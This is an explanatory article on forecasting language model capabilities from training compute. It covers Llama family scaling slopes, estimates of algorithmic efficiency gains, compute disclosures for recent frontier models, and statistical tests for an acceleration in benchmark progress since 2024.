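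With so much scatter, it may be more useful to ask how well the best models do at a given amount of compute. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, fit an S-curve to the 98th percentile of scores among post-trained models. For a base model pretrained with 10^24 FLOP, they estimate attainable scores of 56% on MMLU-Pro, 42% on GPQA and 54% on MATH Level 5. Up to March 2025, the 98th-percentile score at a given amount of compute barely changed from one period to the next on four of the six benchmarks they studied, but it kept rising on MATH.

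Those periods mostly lasted three months, and the edge moved a great deal over a longer span. In a separate fit that uses parameter count instead of compute, the attainable MMLU-Pro score for a 13-billion-parameter model rises from 15% at the start of the data to 52% at the end, in early 2026. On MATH Level 5, it rises from 3% to 94%. More training text per parameter accounts for some of this, but Zhang and colleagues found that post-training matters far more for some benchmarks than others. Base models without post-training come close to the upper edge on MMLU-Pro, which mostly tests knowledge, but fall far short of it on MATH. A fit of mathematics scores to pretraining compute therefore depends largely on the post-training methods in use at the time.

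### A few common factors

Ruan and colleagues made the scatter easier to understand by adding an intermediate step between compute and scores. They took the scores of 77 base models from 21 families on eight standard benchmarks, including MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval, and looked for weighted sums of the eight scores that capture the most variation between models. The first sum is close to a general average and accounts for nearly 80% of the variation. Adding a second, which emphasises mathematics and code, and a third, which mostly reflects programming, brings the total to about 97%.

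This suggests a model in two parts:

capability = family's slope × log(compute) + family's constant

log-odds of a task score = weighted sum of capabilities + task's constant

Each family has its own version of the first equation, but all families share the second. Two families can therefore need very different amounts of compute to reach the same general ability, but once there they should do about equally well on a new task. Ruan and colleagues found that within families, the first factor rises linearly with the logarithm of compute (R² above 0.9). This test is less demanding than it appears, since most families contain only a few model sizes and a line usually fits three or four rising points quite well.

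The differences between families are large, as these figures from their dataset show. Random guessing on MMLU earns 25%.

| Base model | Training compute (FLOP) | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 2.3 × 10^22 | 58% |
| OPT-66B | 7.1 × 10^22 | 27% |
| Qwen-14B | 2.5 × 10^23 | 68% |
| BLOOM-176B | 3.9 × 10^23 | 31% |
| Llama 2-70B | 8.4 × 10^23 | 70% |
| Falcon-180B | 3.8 × 10^24 | 70% |

Falcon-180B used four and a half times as much compute as Llama 2-70B to reach the same score. BLOOM used 17 times as much compute as Phi-2 but scored barely above chance. Fitting a single curve to these six models would therefore reveal little about the effect of extra compute.

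The shared second equation is more useful for prediction. Ruan and colleagues fitted it to weaker models and tested it on stronger ones, including on four tasks that Wei and colleagues had classed as emergent. Scores followed smooth S-curves, and the capability factors predicted the stronger models' results much more accurately than training compute did. The same approach, applied to instruction-tuned models, predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent from the results of much weaker models.

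However, this method predicts one set of scores from another. To use it for an untrained model, a forecaster must still estimate the model's capability from compute, using the slope and constant for its family. The method is also little help in predicting how the separate factors will grow across the field. Zhang and colleagues repeated the analysis on their own six benchmarks and again found that three factors accounted for about 95% of the variation, but only the first clearly increased with pretraining compute.

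### ECI points per tenfold in three Llama families

Meta's Llama models are the best public material for estimating a family's slope on the ECI, since Meta published their sizes and token counts. For the first generation, the rule of thumb from pretraining gives

7B: 6 × (6.7 × 10^9) × (1.0 × 10^12) = 4.0 × 10^22 FLOP

65B: 6 × (65.2 × 10^9) × (1.4 × 10^12) = 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP

That is a 13.6-fold increase, or 1.13 orders of magnitude. In Epoch AI's table from September 2026, the two models score 95.96 and 109.71, a gain of 13.75 points, or 12.1 points per tenfold increase in compute. The same calculation for the later generations gives quite different slopes.

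| Comparison | Increase in compute | ECI scores | Points per tenfold | Approximate 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B to 65B | 13.6× | 96.0 to 109.7 | 12.1 | 2 to 22 |
| Llama 2 7B to 70B | 10× | 98.4 to 113.6 | 15.2 | 5 to 25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B to 70B | 8.8× | 115.4 to 125.5 | 10.8 | 2 to 23 |
| Llama 3.1 70B to 405B | 6.0× | 125.5 to 129.0 | 4.5 | −2 to 12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B to 405B | 53× | 115.4 to 129.0 | 7.9 | 4 to 14 |

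Sources disagree on whether Meta trained Llama 2 on 1.8 or 2.0 trillion tokens, but both model sizes were trained on the same number, so the slope doesn't change. The ranges in the last column combine Epoch AI's 90% intervals for the two models as if their errors were independent. If the errors tend to move together, for example because both models were scored on the same tests, the true ranges are narrower. The individual scores are still very uncertain. LLaMA 7B's interval, 85.6 to 103.4, is wider than the gap between its score and the 65B model's.

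The slopes vary even more between neighbouring sizes. Llama 2 gains 27 points per tenfold increase in compute from 7B to 13B, loses 2 from 13B to 34B, and gains 28 from 34B to 70B. The 34B model scores 104.6, a point below the 13B model. Scaling laws give no reason to expect this pattern, so most of it must come from the particular models or from which benchmarks each was tested on. The slope also differs between Llama 3, which Meta released in April 2024, and Llama 3.1, released three months later. The 8B and 70B models used nearly the same pretraining compute in both releases, but the slope is 6.6 points per tenfold for Llama 3 and 10.8 for Llama 3.1, so a difference of four points can evidently arise without any change in scale.

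Ho and colleagues found the same order among the three generations in earlier data. Their slopes, converted to the ECI scale, are roughly 10, 11 and 7 points per tenfold increase in training compute. They could not explain the low slope for Llama 3.1 and trusted it less than the others, but had no strong reason to exclude it. Their estimates of algorithmic progress depend heavily on which slope they use.

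Part of the explanation may be that the Llama 3.1 figure covers larger models. The corrected Chinchilla formula was fitted to other text, but it gives a rough expectation. It predicts that the loss falls by about 0.10 per tenfold increase in compute from the smallest to the largest model of the first two generations and from 8B to 70B in the third, but by only 0.05 from 70B to 405B. Meta trained the three sizes on nearly the same amount of text, so the extra compute went almost entirely into parameters, and adding parameters could remove only a small part of the remaining loss. Halving the slope from 10.8 would give 5.4, not far from the 4.5 in the table.

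How Meta trained the smaller models may also have flattened the slope. Meta trained them on far more text than was best for their compute budget, because small models are cheaper to run. It then used the 405B model to improve them during post-training, which would narrow the gap on any benchmark where the ECI uses the post-trained versions.

Comparing model generations at similar compute gives a rough idea of how much training methods and data matter. Llama 3-8B used about 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, slightly less than Llama 2-70B's 8.4 × 10^23, and scores 116.3 against 113.6. The newer model appears to be 2.7 points better with a ninth of the parameters, but the intervals (108.7 to 119.3 and 106.0 to 117.5) mostly overlap. Results on individual benchmarks are also mixed. In the data that Ruan and colleagues collected, the Llama 2 base model leads on MMLU by 70% to 66% and on four other shared benchmarks,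 while Llama 3-8B leads on HumanEval by 38% to 30%. Nine months of better methods and much more training text had made an 8B model roughly equal to a 70B one, though which was better depended on the use.

### What the pooled slope mixes together

Release date is the most serious problem with pooled data. Because compute and methods improved together, the line through the models reflects

pooled slope ≈ effect of compute + (yearly gain from methods × years per tenfold)

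Suppose that a tenfold increase in compute adds 10 ECI points, methods add 4 points a year, and compute takes a year and a half to grow tenfold. The pooled line then rises by 16 points per tenfold increase in compute, and attributing all of that rise to compute overstates its effect by 60%. In a small example from the Llama models, the slope from Llama 2-7B to Llama 3-8B is 19 points per tenfold increase, compared with 15 within Llama 2 over nearly the same range of compute.

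But the bias does not always make the line steeper. From LLaMA 65B to Llama 3.1 405B, training compute grew 69-fold and the ECI score rose by 19.3 points, or 10.5 per tenfold increase in compute, which is no steeper than the slopes within the first two generations. This is probably because better methods raised the whole curve from one generation to the next, which roughly offset the flattening of each generation's curve at high compute. Families that each have diminishing returns can therefore produce a straight line across generations. Extending that line to future models assumes that compute will keep growing and that methods will keep improving at about the same pace relative to it. If methods stalled, the slope within a family would be a better guide, and at the top of the Llama 3.1 range that slope was less than half as steep as the line across generations.

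Release-period constants, like those used by Mertens and colleagues, remove some of the bias. Each of their three periods is longer than half a year, so compute and methods can still rise together within a period. Mertens and colleagues got similar results with quarterly constants and with a smooth time trend, so the choice of periods probably doesn't explain their main findings.

A second weakness is the uncertainty in compute figures for proprietary models. Random errors in compute flatten a fitted slope, because they spread the points horizontally without changing the scores. The effect is small across the whole sample, where models at the 95th percentile used 1,321 times as much compute as those at the 5th, but it is larger among the largest models, which span a narrower range of compute and whose compute outsiders often have to guess. Some of the drop in slope from 1.10 to 0.47 may come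 from such errors, although the similar drop within Llama 3, whose compute is known, suggests that much of it is real.

A single uncertain compute estimate can also strongly affect conclusions about the frontier. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of frontier performance to compute. In their data, the best MMLU-Pro score rose from 30% (Llama 2-70B) to 85% (GPT-4.5), a gain of 2.5 in log-odds. They calculate that scaling alone would have added 2.9, using an outside estimate that GPT-4.5 took about 4 × 10^27 FLOP to train. If the true figure were a tenth of that, scaling would have added 2.1. With the slope for larger models instead of the overall slope, it would have added only 1.7, about 70% of the gain. Scaling remained the main source of frontier growth when they excluded all models with estimates from this source, so the broad conclusion doesn't depend on GPT-4.5, but the exact percentage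 is much less certain.

Benchmark questions also end up in training data, and developers train their models on material that resembles the tests. Newer models have had more opportunity for both, and the resulting gains can be mistaken for general progress. According to Zhang and colleagues, *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) reports that training on test-like material can make benchmark performance look more predictable than it otherwise would. It can also change the slope of scores against compute. Extra mathematics training helped the 8B Llama 3 but not the 405B model, so giving it to models of every size would have made scale look less valuable. Meta says it kept the training sets of common benchmarks out of the high-quality text that it used at the end of pretraining.

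Zhang and colleagues looked for leakage by comparing scores on two mathematics tests across 90 models. All the models came out after MATH-500, but only some came out after the AIME 2025 exam in February 2025. If the AIME questions had leaked, the later models should have done better on AIME than their MATH-500 scores predicted. They did slightly better, but chance could easily produce a difference that size (p = 0.15). The comparison can't rule out a modest effect. Even a clear difference wouldn't have proved leakage, since the later models may also have had more training on competition mathematics.

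Training on other models' outputs has a more predictable effect. It raises small models' scores, which makes the slope look too shallow, because the usual compute count omits the computation that produced those outputs. Ruan and colleagues think this omission is probably why Microsoft's Phi models are such outliers. Mertens and colleagues estimate that small developers would need 60 times as much compute as Microsoft to match its results. They count the use of teacher models as part of a company's technical advantage, so this figure may reflect a good deal of computation done elsewhere. For the same reason, Ho and colleagues dropped models known to be distilled.

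A weak small model has the opposite effect. *Open-sci-ref-0.02* (2025), which presents a set of reference models trained under fixed conditions, shows EuroLLM-1.7B scoring below several of those models despite using more compute. A line from EuroLLM-1.7B to a larger model would start too low, and would be steep partly because the small model is poor rather than because the recipe scales well.

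## How fast the compute needed for a given score has fallen

A line fitted to benchmark scores and training compute reflects the methods and data that developers had at the time. As these improve, models reach the same scores with less compute, and forecasts from the old line are too low. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, used about the same training compute as GPT-3 but scores far higher on MMLU. In a 2026 review for Epoch AI, Anson Ho used the relation between compute and MMLU scores among OpenAI's non-reasoning models to convert this improvement into an equivalent increase in compute. By this estimate, the compute needed for a given score fell two- to fivefold each year.

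Researchers often combine this algorithmic progress with the growth of compute in a single quantity:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain

The efficiency gain is how many times more compute the older methods would need to get the same result. If it is threefold a year, a new model released two years after someone fits a line relating score to compute would perform as if it had nine times its actual compute. In Ho and colleagues' data, the Llama families gain about 9 ECI points on average per tenfold increase in compute, so the new model would score almost 9 points above the line.

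### Estimates from public models

The best-known estimate comes from a 2024 paper by Ho, Besiroglu and others, *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected more than 200 measurements of how well models from 2012 to 2023 predicted two standard bodies of text, so the paper concerns pretraining loss and not benchmark scores. In essence, they used the Chinchilla formula but let each parameter and each training token count for more as the years passed:

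L = E + A/(N × p^t)^α + B/(D × q^t)^β

Here t is time in years, and p and q are the factors by which parameters and tokens become more effective each year. To reach the same loss a year later, a developer needs only 1/p as many parameters and 1/q as many tokens. Since compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, the compute needed falls by a factor of p × q. The team estimated this factor at about 3, so the compute needed halved roughly every eight months.

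The 95% confidence interval, recalculated with updated data, runs from 1.5× to 64× a year. The model also treats all developers as equally good at any given time, though they aren't. Parker Whitfill argued that this could bias the estimate in either direction and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower, an objection Ho calls potentially devastating.

In the paper that introduced the method behind the ECI, Ho and colleagues made a second estimate from benchmark scores. They assumed that

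capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k is the effect of compute and b is the quality of the methods and data. They took k from the three Llama families, for which it averages 0.168. They then subtracted the effect of compute from the capability of each frontier model, leaving out models known to be distilled, and found that b rose by 0.297 a year, or about 7 ECI points. To gain that much from compute alone, a developer would have to multiply it each year by

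e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

The result depends heavily on k. With the value for Llama 2, 0.20, the compute needed falls about 4× a year, and with the value for Llama 3.1, 0.12, it falls about 20×. A lower k raises the estimate because it attributes more of the yearly improvement to better methods and makes each point of that improvement correspond to more compute. Allowing for statistical error within each family widens the range to between 1× and 50×. Ho and colleagues also tracked the models with the highest b instead of those with the highest scores, and got 9× a year, with estimates from 3× to 40×.

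Aaron Scher measured the fall in compute more directly in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), written for MIRI, an AI safety non-profit. For each of a range of scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, he found the models from 2023 to 2025 that had reached that score with less compute than any earlier model. He then fitted a line through each series of models to estimate how fast the minimum compute fell. The median fall was 16× a year, and the mean, weighted by his own judgement of each series, was about 60×. He expected a 20× fall over the following year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

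A critic objected that most of the result came from two models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. Their developers had apparently used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so almost any later model would look much more efficient by comparison. When Scher reran the analysis without them, the weighted mean fell to 44×, but the median stayed at 16×. The critic accepted that the objection was wrong, but noted that the mean had still fallen a lot for so few models removed. Both agreed that 3× a year is too low an estimate for this kind of progress.

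The outlier objection is therefore mostly wrong, but the method is still fragile because each line is based on only a few models. The slopes for individual scores range from 2× to about 30,000× a year. Scher's comparison of two Alibaba models is easier to assess. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it with roughly a tenth of the training compute, a pace of about 40× a year. But the newer model reasons at length before answering, and writes so many more tokens that it costs more to run. Part of the apparent saving in training compute therefore comes from using more compute at inference.

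### Why the estimates differ

The estimates cover different years and measure different things.

| Estimate | Models released | Measure | Compared models | Yearly fall in compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and others, 2024 | 2012–2023 | Pretraining loss | All, with one fitted trend | 3× (1.5–64×) |
| Ho and colleagues | Up to 2025 | Many benchmarks | Highest scores | 6× (1–50×) |
| Ho and colleagues | Up to 2025 | Many benchmarks | Best methods | 9× (3–40×) |
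| Scher, for MIRI | 2023–2025 | Ten benchmarks | Least compute for a score | 16–60× |

Pretraining loss does not reflect many of the improvements that benchmarks measure. Developers pay experts to write training material on the subjects that benchmarks test, which can raise scores considerably without making the model much better at predicting ordinary text. Pretraining loss also excludes everything that post-training adds. Benchmark scores, however, include gains from tuning to the tests.

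The largest difference is between frontier progress, which is the improvement in what a developer can achieve with the largest amounts of compute, and catch-up, which is the fall in the compute needed to match an existing score. Catch-up can be much faster, because a later developer can train on the outputs of the model it wants to match. According to the review for Epoch AI, DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with about 3% of the teacher's training compute. This single step cut the compute about thirtyfold, but it required an existing teacher and would not have helped anyone train a model better than that teacher.

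Post-training also complicates the comparison, because Scher's compute figures generally cover only pretraining while the scores include gains from post-training. The omitted post-training compute is probably small for most of these models, but it was large for Grok 4, for example. A 2025 estimate by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker also included some gains from post-training but was 3× a year, with a range of 2× to 40×, so the treatment of post-training cannot explain the whole difference.

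Estimates of 3× to 9× are more relevant for extrapolating the frontier than Scher's figures for catch-up. Ho's best guess in 2026, counting all training compute, was about 10× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×.

### Gains that grow with scale

Most of these estimates assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and others tested this by training small LSTMs (an older type of network that processes text one token at a time) and Transformers (the design behind nearly all current language models). To reach the same loss as a modern Transformer, the LSTM needed 6.3 times as much compute at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as much at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. Extending the curves to 10^23 FLOP gives an advantage of more than 20,000×. Most of it comes from two changes, the move to Transformers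 and the rebalancing of parameters and text that Hoffmann and colleagues recommended.

A yearly rate of algorithmic progress can partly reflect growth in compute rather than new algorithms. Between the two measured points, the Transformer's advantage over LSTMs grew about 2.6-fold for every tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, if a field adopted Transformers and then invented nothing more, but used 4.5 times as much compute each year, its methods would seem to become about 1.9 times as efficient every year compared with LSTMs. This part of the measured progress would stop if compute stopped growing.

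The numbers in this example are extrapolated from much smaller runs. Gundlach's runs used 10^13 to 10^18 FLOP, and the LSTM runs stayed below 10^17, so the figure for 10^23 assumes that the pattern holds over at least five more orders of magnitude. The experiments also didn't cover post-training, and the team took its figure for better data from earlier literature. Its overall estimate, 2.23× a year at 10^23 FLOP, is lower than most others, perhaps because of these omissions.

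How much scale-dependence matters also depends on how often progress is measured. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) considers whether AI systems that do AI research could make progress accelerate without more compute. That is less likely if most efficiency gains appear only as compute grows. But he thinks AI companies measure their methods against recent ones, which leaves little time for compute to grow in between.

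He illustrates this with invented numbers. A company trains its best model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. With its 2025 methods, it would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the 2026 model, so the efficiency gain appears to be about 3.3×. To remove the effect of scale, the company should instead train a model with the 2026 methods and only 10^25 FLOP, then work out how much compute it would need to match that model with the 2025 methods. If it would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, the gain at constant compute is 2.5×. The correction is modest because compute grew only threefold between the two measurements, whereas a comparison of LSTMs with Transformers at today's scale spans many orders of magnitude.

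Davidson's reasoning is sound for the comparison he describes, but he is guessing that companies calculate their figures this way, and only their own experiments could show how large the correction is. The public estimates also cover longer periods, and the 2024 estimate spans eleven years, so scale-dependent gains could account for much more of it.

### Gains from data

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Steven Byrnes estimates that, apart from the Transformer and the Hoffmann correction, improvements to the core algorithms since 2018 have produced a total gain of less than tenfold, or about 30% a year. Mixture-of-experts models, which activate only some of their parameters for each token, contribute two- to threefold. Five other well-known changes that Gundlach tested together add less than 1.5×, and Byrnes allows another twofold for everything that study left out.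 He attributes much of the remaining improvement to data, including expert-written material and text from stronger models. Engineering gains such as keeping chips busier save money and time but don't reduce the number of operations in a training run.

Byrnes checks his account against nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training it costs about $73, while GPT-2 cost around $43,000 seven years earlier, a 600-fold fall. He suggests that this could be the product of 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from better algorithms, 2.5× from better use of the hardware and 8× from better data. Only the algorithms and data reduce the FLOP count, together by 40× in seven years, or about 1.7× a year, which is well below the published estimates. The split is a guess, and Byrnes says he is far from an expert on this topic. It also applies to a very small model, where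 scale-dependent methods help least.

One reply, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, points to three model families whose developers used neither distillation nor data resembling the benchmarks. DeepMind's Gopher reached the same score as Cerebras-GPT and Pythia on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, with about a tenth of the compute, and no published change in algorithm obviously explains the difference. This shows that large differences can arise without distillation. But Gopher is the oldest of the three, so the comparison shows a gap between developers, of the kind Mertens and colleagues measured, rather than progress over time. Better selection of ordinary web text could also explain the gap, which would fit Byrnes's account.

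Whether gains come from data or from scale matters for extrapolation. Gains that depend on scale should fade when compute stops growing, but a developer can keep improving its data at constant compute. In the review for Epoch AI, Ho notes that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and he thinks better data is the more likely explanation.

### Adding up a year's progress

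If every tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same number of ECI points, a year's progress is

points per year = points per tenfold × (yearly tenfolds of compute + yearly tenfolds of efficiency)

Growth of 4.5× a year, the middle of Epoch AI's range for pretraining compute, is 0.65 tenfolds on a logarithmic scale. The 3× efficiency gain from the 2024 paper is 0.48. With the average Llama slope of 9.2 points, the pre-reasoning era should have brought

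9.2 × (0.65 + 0.48) = 10.4 points a year

of which compute supplied 6.0 and better methods and data 4.4. The measured rate was somewhat lower. The slope that Ho and colleagues found up to April 2024 comes to about 8.4 points a year on the ECI scale. To match it exactly, efficiency would have had to improve by only 1.8× a year. The Llama 2 slope of 11 points lowers this to 1.3×, and the Llama 3.1 slope of 6.6 points raises it to 4.2×. The 3× estimate therefore fits the pre-reasoning record tolerably well, but so would anything from very slow algorithmic progress to a fourfold gain each year.

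After April 2024, scores rose about 16.4 points a year. If each tenfold increase in effective compute adds 9.2 points, effective compute must have grown about 60-fold a year (1.78 tenfold increases). The next table shows how much of this growth had to come from efficiency, depending on how fast training compute grew and how many points a tenfold increase adds.

| Yearly growth in training compute | 11 points per tenfold | 9.2 points per tenfold | 6.6 points per tenfold |
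|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5× | 7× | 13× | 70× |
| 2× | 16× | 30× | 160× |
| None | 31× | 60× | 310× |

If compute kept growing at its earlier pace, an efficiency gain of 13× a year would be enough, which is close to Ho's best guess. If compute only doubled each year, the gain would have to be 30×. Both figures are much larger than the 1.8× for the earlier period, even though all three assume that a tenfold increase in compute raises the score by the same amount.

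The 30× rate includes the effects of everything other than training compute, such as reinforcement learning, longer answers and any tuning to the benchmarks, so it doesn't measure how fast pretraining methods improved. Ho and Berg estimate that the first reasoning models brought a gain equivalent to about ten times as much compute on tests such as GPQA and MATH. With compute growing 4.5× a year, a single gain of that size would account for the difference between the earlier and later efficiency rates for only a little over a year. Developers would have to keep finding improvements to sustain the faster pace for longer.

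The calculation also depends on the slope being constant. Within Llama 3.1, the gain per tenfold increase in compute fell to 4.5 points between the two largest models. If that flattening is general, compute contributed less at the frontier than the table implies, and other improvements contributed more. Scale-dependent methods have the opposite effect, because they make the slope steeper over time. Part of the identity's efficiency term then depends on the compute term, so one cannot change while the other stays fixed.

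### How much compute recent models used

For most recent frontier models, the compute figure is a guess. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), reported that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10^26 FLOP. He was repeating a disclosure by his co-founder Sam McCandlish, who had said the same day that outsiders typically overestimated these models' compute, according to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026). The 10^26 figure includes post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026).

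According to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Kaplan concluded from this that algorithmic progress had become the main source of capability growth, and that training compute is now a much worse indicator of a model's ability than pretraining loss. He thought a developer might even be able to stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 FLOP in a single run. He still called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since companies also need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

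Llama 3.1 405B used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP in 2024. At 4.5× growth a year from there, training compute would have passed 10^26 FLOP in early 2025 and reached 10^27 by about September 2026. A late-2026 model under 10^26 FLOP would therefore have used less than a tenth of the compute on this trend. Anthropic was below the trend at the start of this period too. In March 2025 Willison (2025) quoted Anthropic's statement to the writer Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model, although future models would be much bigger.

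The disclosure covers only "most" models, so it doesn't show how much compute the best ones used. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thinks the largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes a guess by Ryan Greenblatt that Mythos took around 10^27 FLOP, which is compatible with the disclosure if Mythos is one of the exceptions. The limit also applies to single training runs, so it leaves out the compute used to train any larger model that supplied training text. Anthropic may also be unusual, since McCandlish said the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, though it cannot see their figures (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026).

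Outside estimates of compute can be wrong, as Nesov's reaction to the disclosure shows. He had supposed that a model in the Opus 4 series took about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips running in a low-precision number format. He then lowered this to about 25,000 chips in a format that allows half as many operations per second, which reduced his compute estimate fourfold. He meant both estimates to fit the same public information about what the model costs to run. At 9.2 ECI points per tenfold increase in compute, a fourfold overestimate would wrongly credit compute with 5.5 points, about two-thirds of a year's progress at the rate before April 2024.

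Errors in compute estimates distort the measured yearly rate of algorithmic progress if they grow over time, but not if researchers overestimate every model's compute by the same factor. Growing errors are likely when researchers base their estimates on a company's total chip supply or on the past growth of training runs. Suppose a study has the right figure for Llama 3.1 405B but assigns 10^27 FLOP to a model from September 2026 that used 10^26. The study would understate the total efficiency gain by a factor of ten, or about three per year, so a true rate of 18× a year would appear as 6×.

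This problem affects the estimates from 2024 and 2025 less than it would affect a study of 2026 models. The Llama slopes come from published parameter and token counts, and the 2024 paper stops before most of the secrecy about frontier models. But Ho and colleagues needed compute figures for later frontier models to calculate how fast b had risen, and Scher had to leave out o1 and other models without good estimates. Mertens and colleagues also relied on outside estimates when they credited 80–90% of frontier gains to compute. Kaplan's statement does not overturn their result, because it covers only Anthropic's models and not GPT-4.5. But given his statement, it is unsafe to extend their percentages to 2026 by assuming that each new frontier model used as much compute as the old growth rate predicts.

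## Tests for a change in the yearly rate of progress

Researchers can measure the capability gained per year from scores and release dates alone, without estimating training compute. On both the ECI and METR's time horizon, frontier models have improved faster since some time in 2024 than they did before. The size of the speedup depends on the start date chosen for the earlier trend, and researchers disagree about the cause.

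### A bend in April 2024

Epoch AI first tested for a trend break with 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025. It kept the 17 that had the highest ECI score to date when they came out, and fitted two straight lines that met at a bend. It tried 5,000 dates for the bend and chose the one with the smallest total squared error, 8 April 2024. The frontier rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 after it.

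A line with a bend always fits at least as well as a straight one, because it has two more numbers to adjust. Epoch AI therefore compared the two using the AIC and the BIC, measures of fit that penalise each extra number. The AIC favoured the bent line by 13.5 to 1 and the BIC by 5.7 to 1. Epoch AI also made 2,000 artificial datasets by drawing at random from the real data points, with repeats allowed. The bent line scored better in 90% of them on the AIC and in about 80% on the BIC. This is fairly good evidence against a single constant rate, but it doesn't show that the change was sudden, because Epoch AI had not yet tried a curve that steepens gradually.

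The 90% intervals are wide. The yearly gain is 6 to 11 points before the bend and 13 to 18 points after it, and the speed-up is 1.3 to 3.1 times. The bend could fall anywhere from 17 March 2023, three days after GPT-4 was released, to 19 August 2024, about three weeks before o1-preview was released.

One of the 17 points also seems to have the wrong date. The data list Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro at 132.3 in May 2024, but a later Epoch AI table lists two versions of the model separately, with scores of 127.2 for May and 132.7 for September. The May version would not have set a record. Replacing it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which did set one in June, and repeating the fit puts the bend in mid-May, with slopes of about 8 and 16 points a year. This correction hardly changes the slopes, and the bend still comes four months before the first reasoning models.

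### Eight curves and four measures

In April 2026 Epoch AI ran a more demanding test, which compared curves by how well they predicted later scores. It used four measures of capability:

- the ECI
- the logarithm of METR's time horizon
- an index of several mathematics benchmarks
- an index based on WeirdML V2, in which models write code to solve unusual machine-learning problems

Epoch AI built the last two measures much like the ECI, but from results on individual questions. It then fitted eight curves to each measure. In the formulas for these curves, t is time and the other letters are constants.

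| Curve | Formula | Rate of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | Constant |
| Two separate lines | a + bt, fitted once for reasoning models and once for the others | Can jump and change between the two groups |
| Line with at most one bend | Two joined lines, if the data justify a bend | Changes once or never |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | Rises, but ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Rises by the same amount each year |
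| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Rises, at a pace set by p |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | Rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at time t₀ |

Epoch AI tested each curve on the ECI using expanding-window validation. It fitted the curve to data up to June 2024 and measured the error in the curve's predictions for the next six months, then added one observation and repeated both steps, continuing through the data. This method guards against curves that are flexible enough to fit every fluctuation in past data but predict badly.

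A burst of releases can look like faster progress, so Epoch AI prepared each dataset in four ways. One version contained only record-setting models, and another contained the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two turned the frontier into a daily series. Epoch AI also left out single observations or blocks of data to see whether a different curve would fit best. The main conclusions held in all four versions.

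Progress accelerated on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models fit these three measures best overall. Reasoning models had a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. But several steadily steepening curves also fit individual measures well, so the evidence for an acceleration is stronger than the evidence for a break at a particular moment.

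A single straight line gave the best predictions on WeirdML V2. Epoch AI suggests that this is because recent reinforcement learning has not focused on the benchmark's conditions, which give models only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. But the benchmark has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a real change.

Epoch AI later drew the two lines again for the ECI, using scores up to September 2026. The line through 10 record-setting non-reasoning models, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, rose 6 points a year. The line through 13 record-setting reasoning models, from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5, rose 14 points a year. When o1-mini came out, the reasoning line was 4.7 points above the non-reasoning line, or about nine months of progress at the non-reasoning rate.

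### METR's doubling times

METR reports progress as the time the frontier time horizon takes to double. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) compares estimates from its original 170 tasks with estimates from a revised set of 228. Where METR gives ranges, they are 95% intervals.

| Models included | Original tasks | Revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days |
| 2023 onwards | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
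| 2024 onwards | 109 days | 89 days |

A doubling time of 196 days multiplies the horizon by 3.6 each year, and one of 89 days multiplies it by 17. The 196-day figure covers 2019 onwards, so it already includes the fast recent years that the 89-day figure covers. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, published in August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt gave doubling times of about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025, which puts most of the speed-up in 2025. In its first break test on the time horizon, Epoch AI found a 40% acceleration in October 2024, which is smaller and six months later than the break in the ECI.

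The choice of tasks affects the doubling time considerably. The revised tasks lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the line between them steeper. METR had measured how long humans took on only 5 of the 31 tasks estimated to take eight hours or more. The January figures in the table predate METR's March 2026 correction of a mistake in its fitting procedure.

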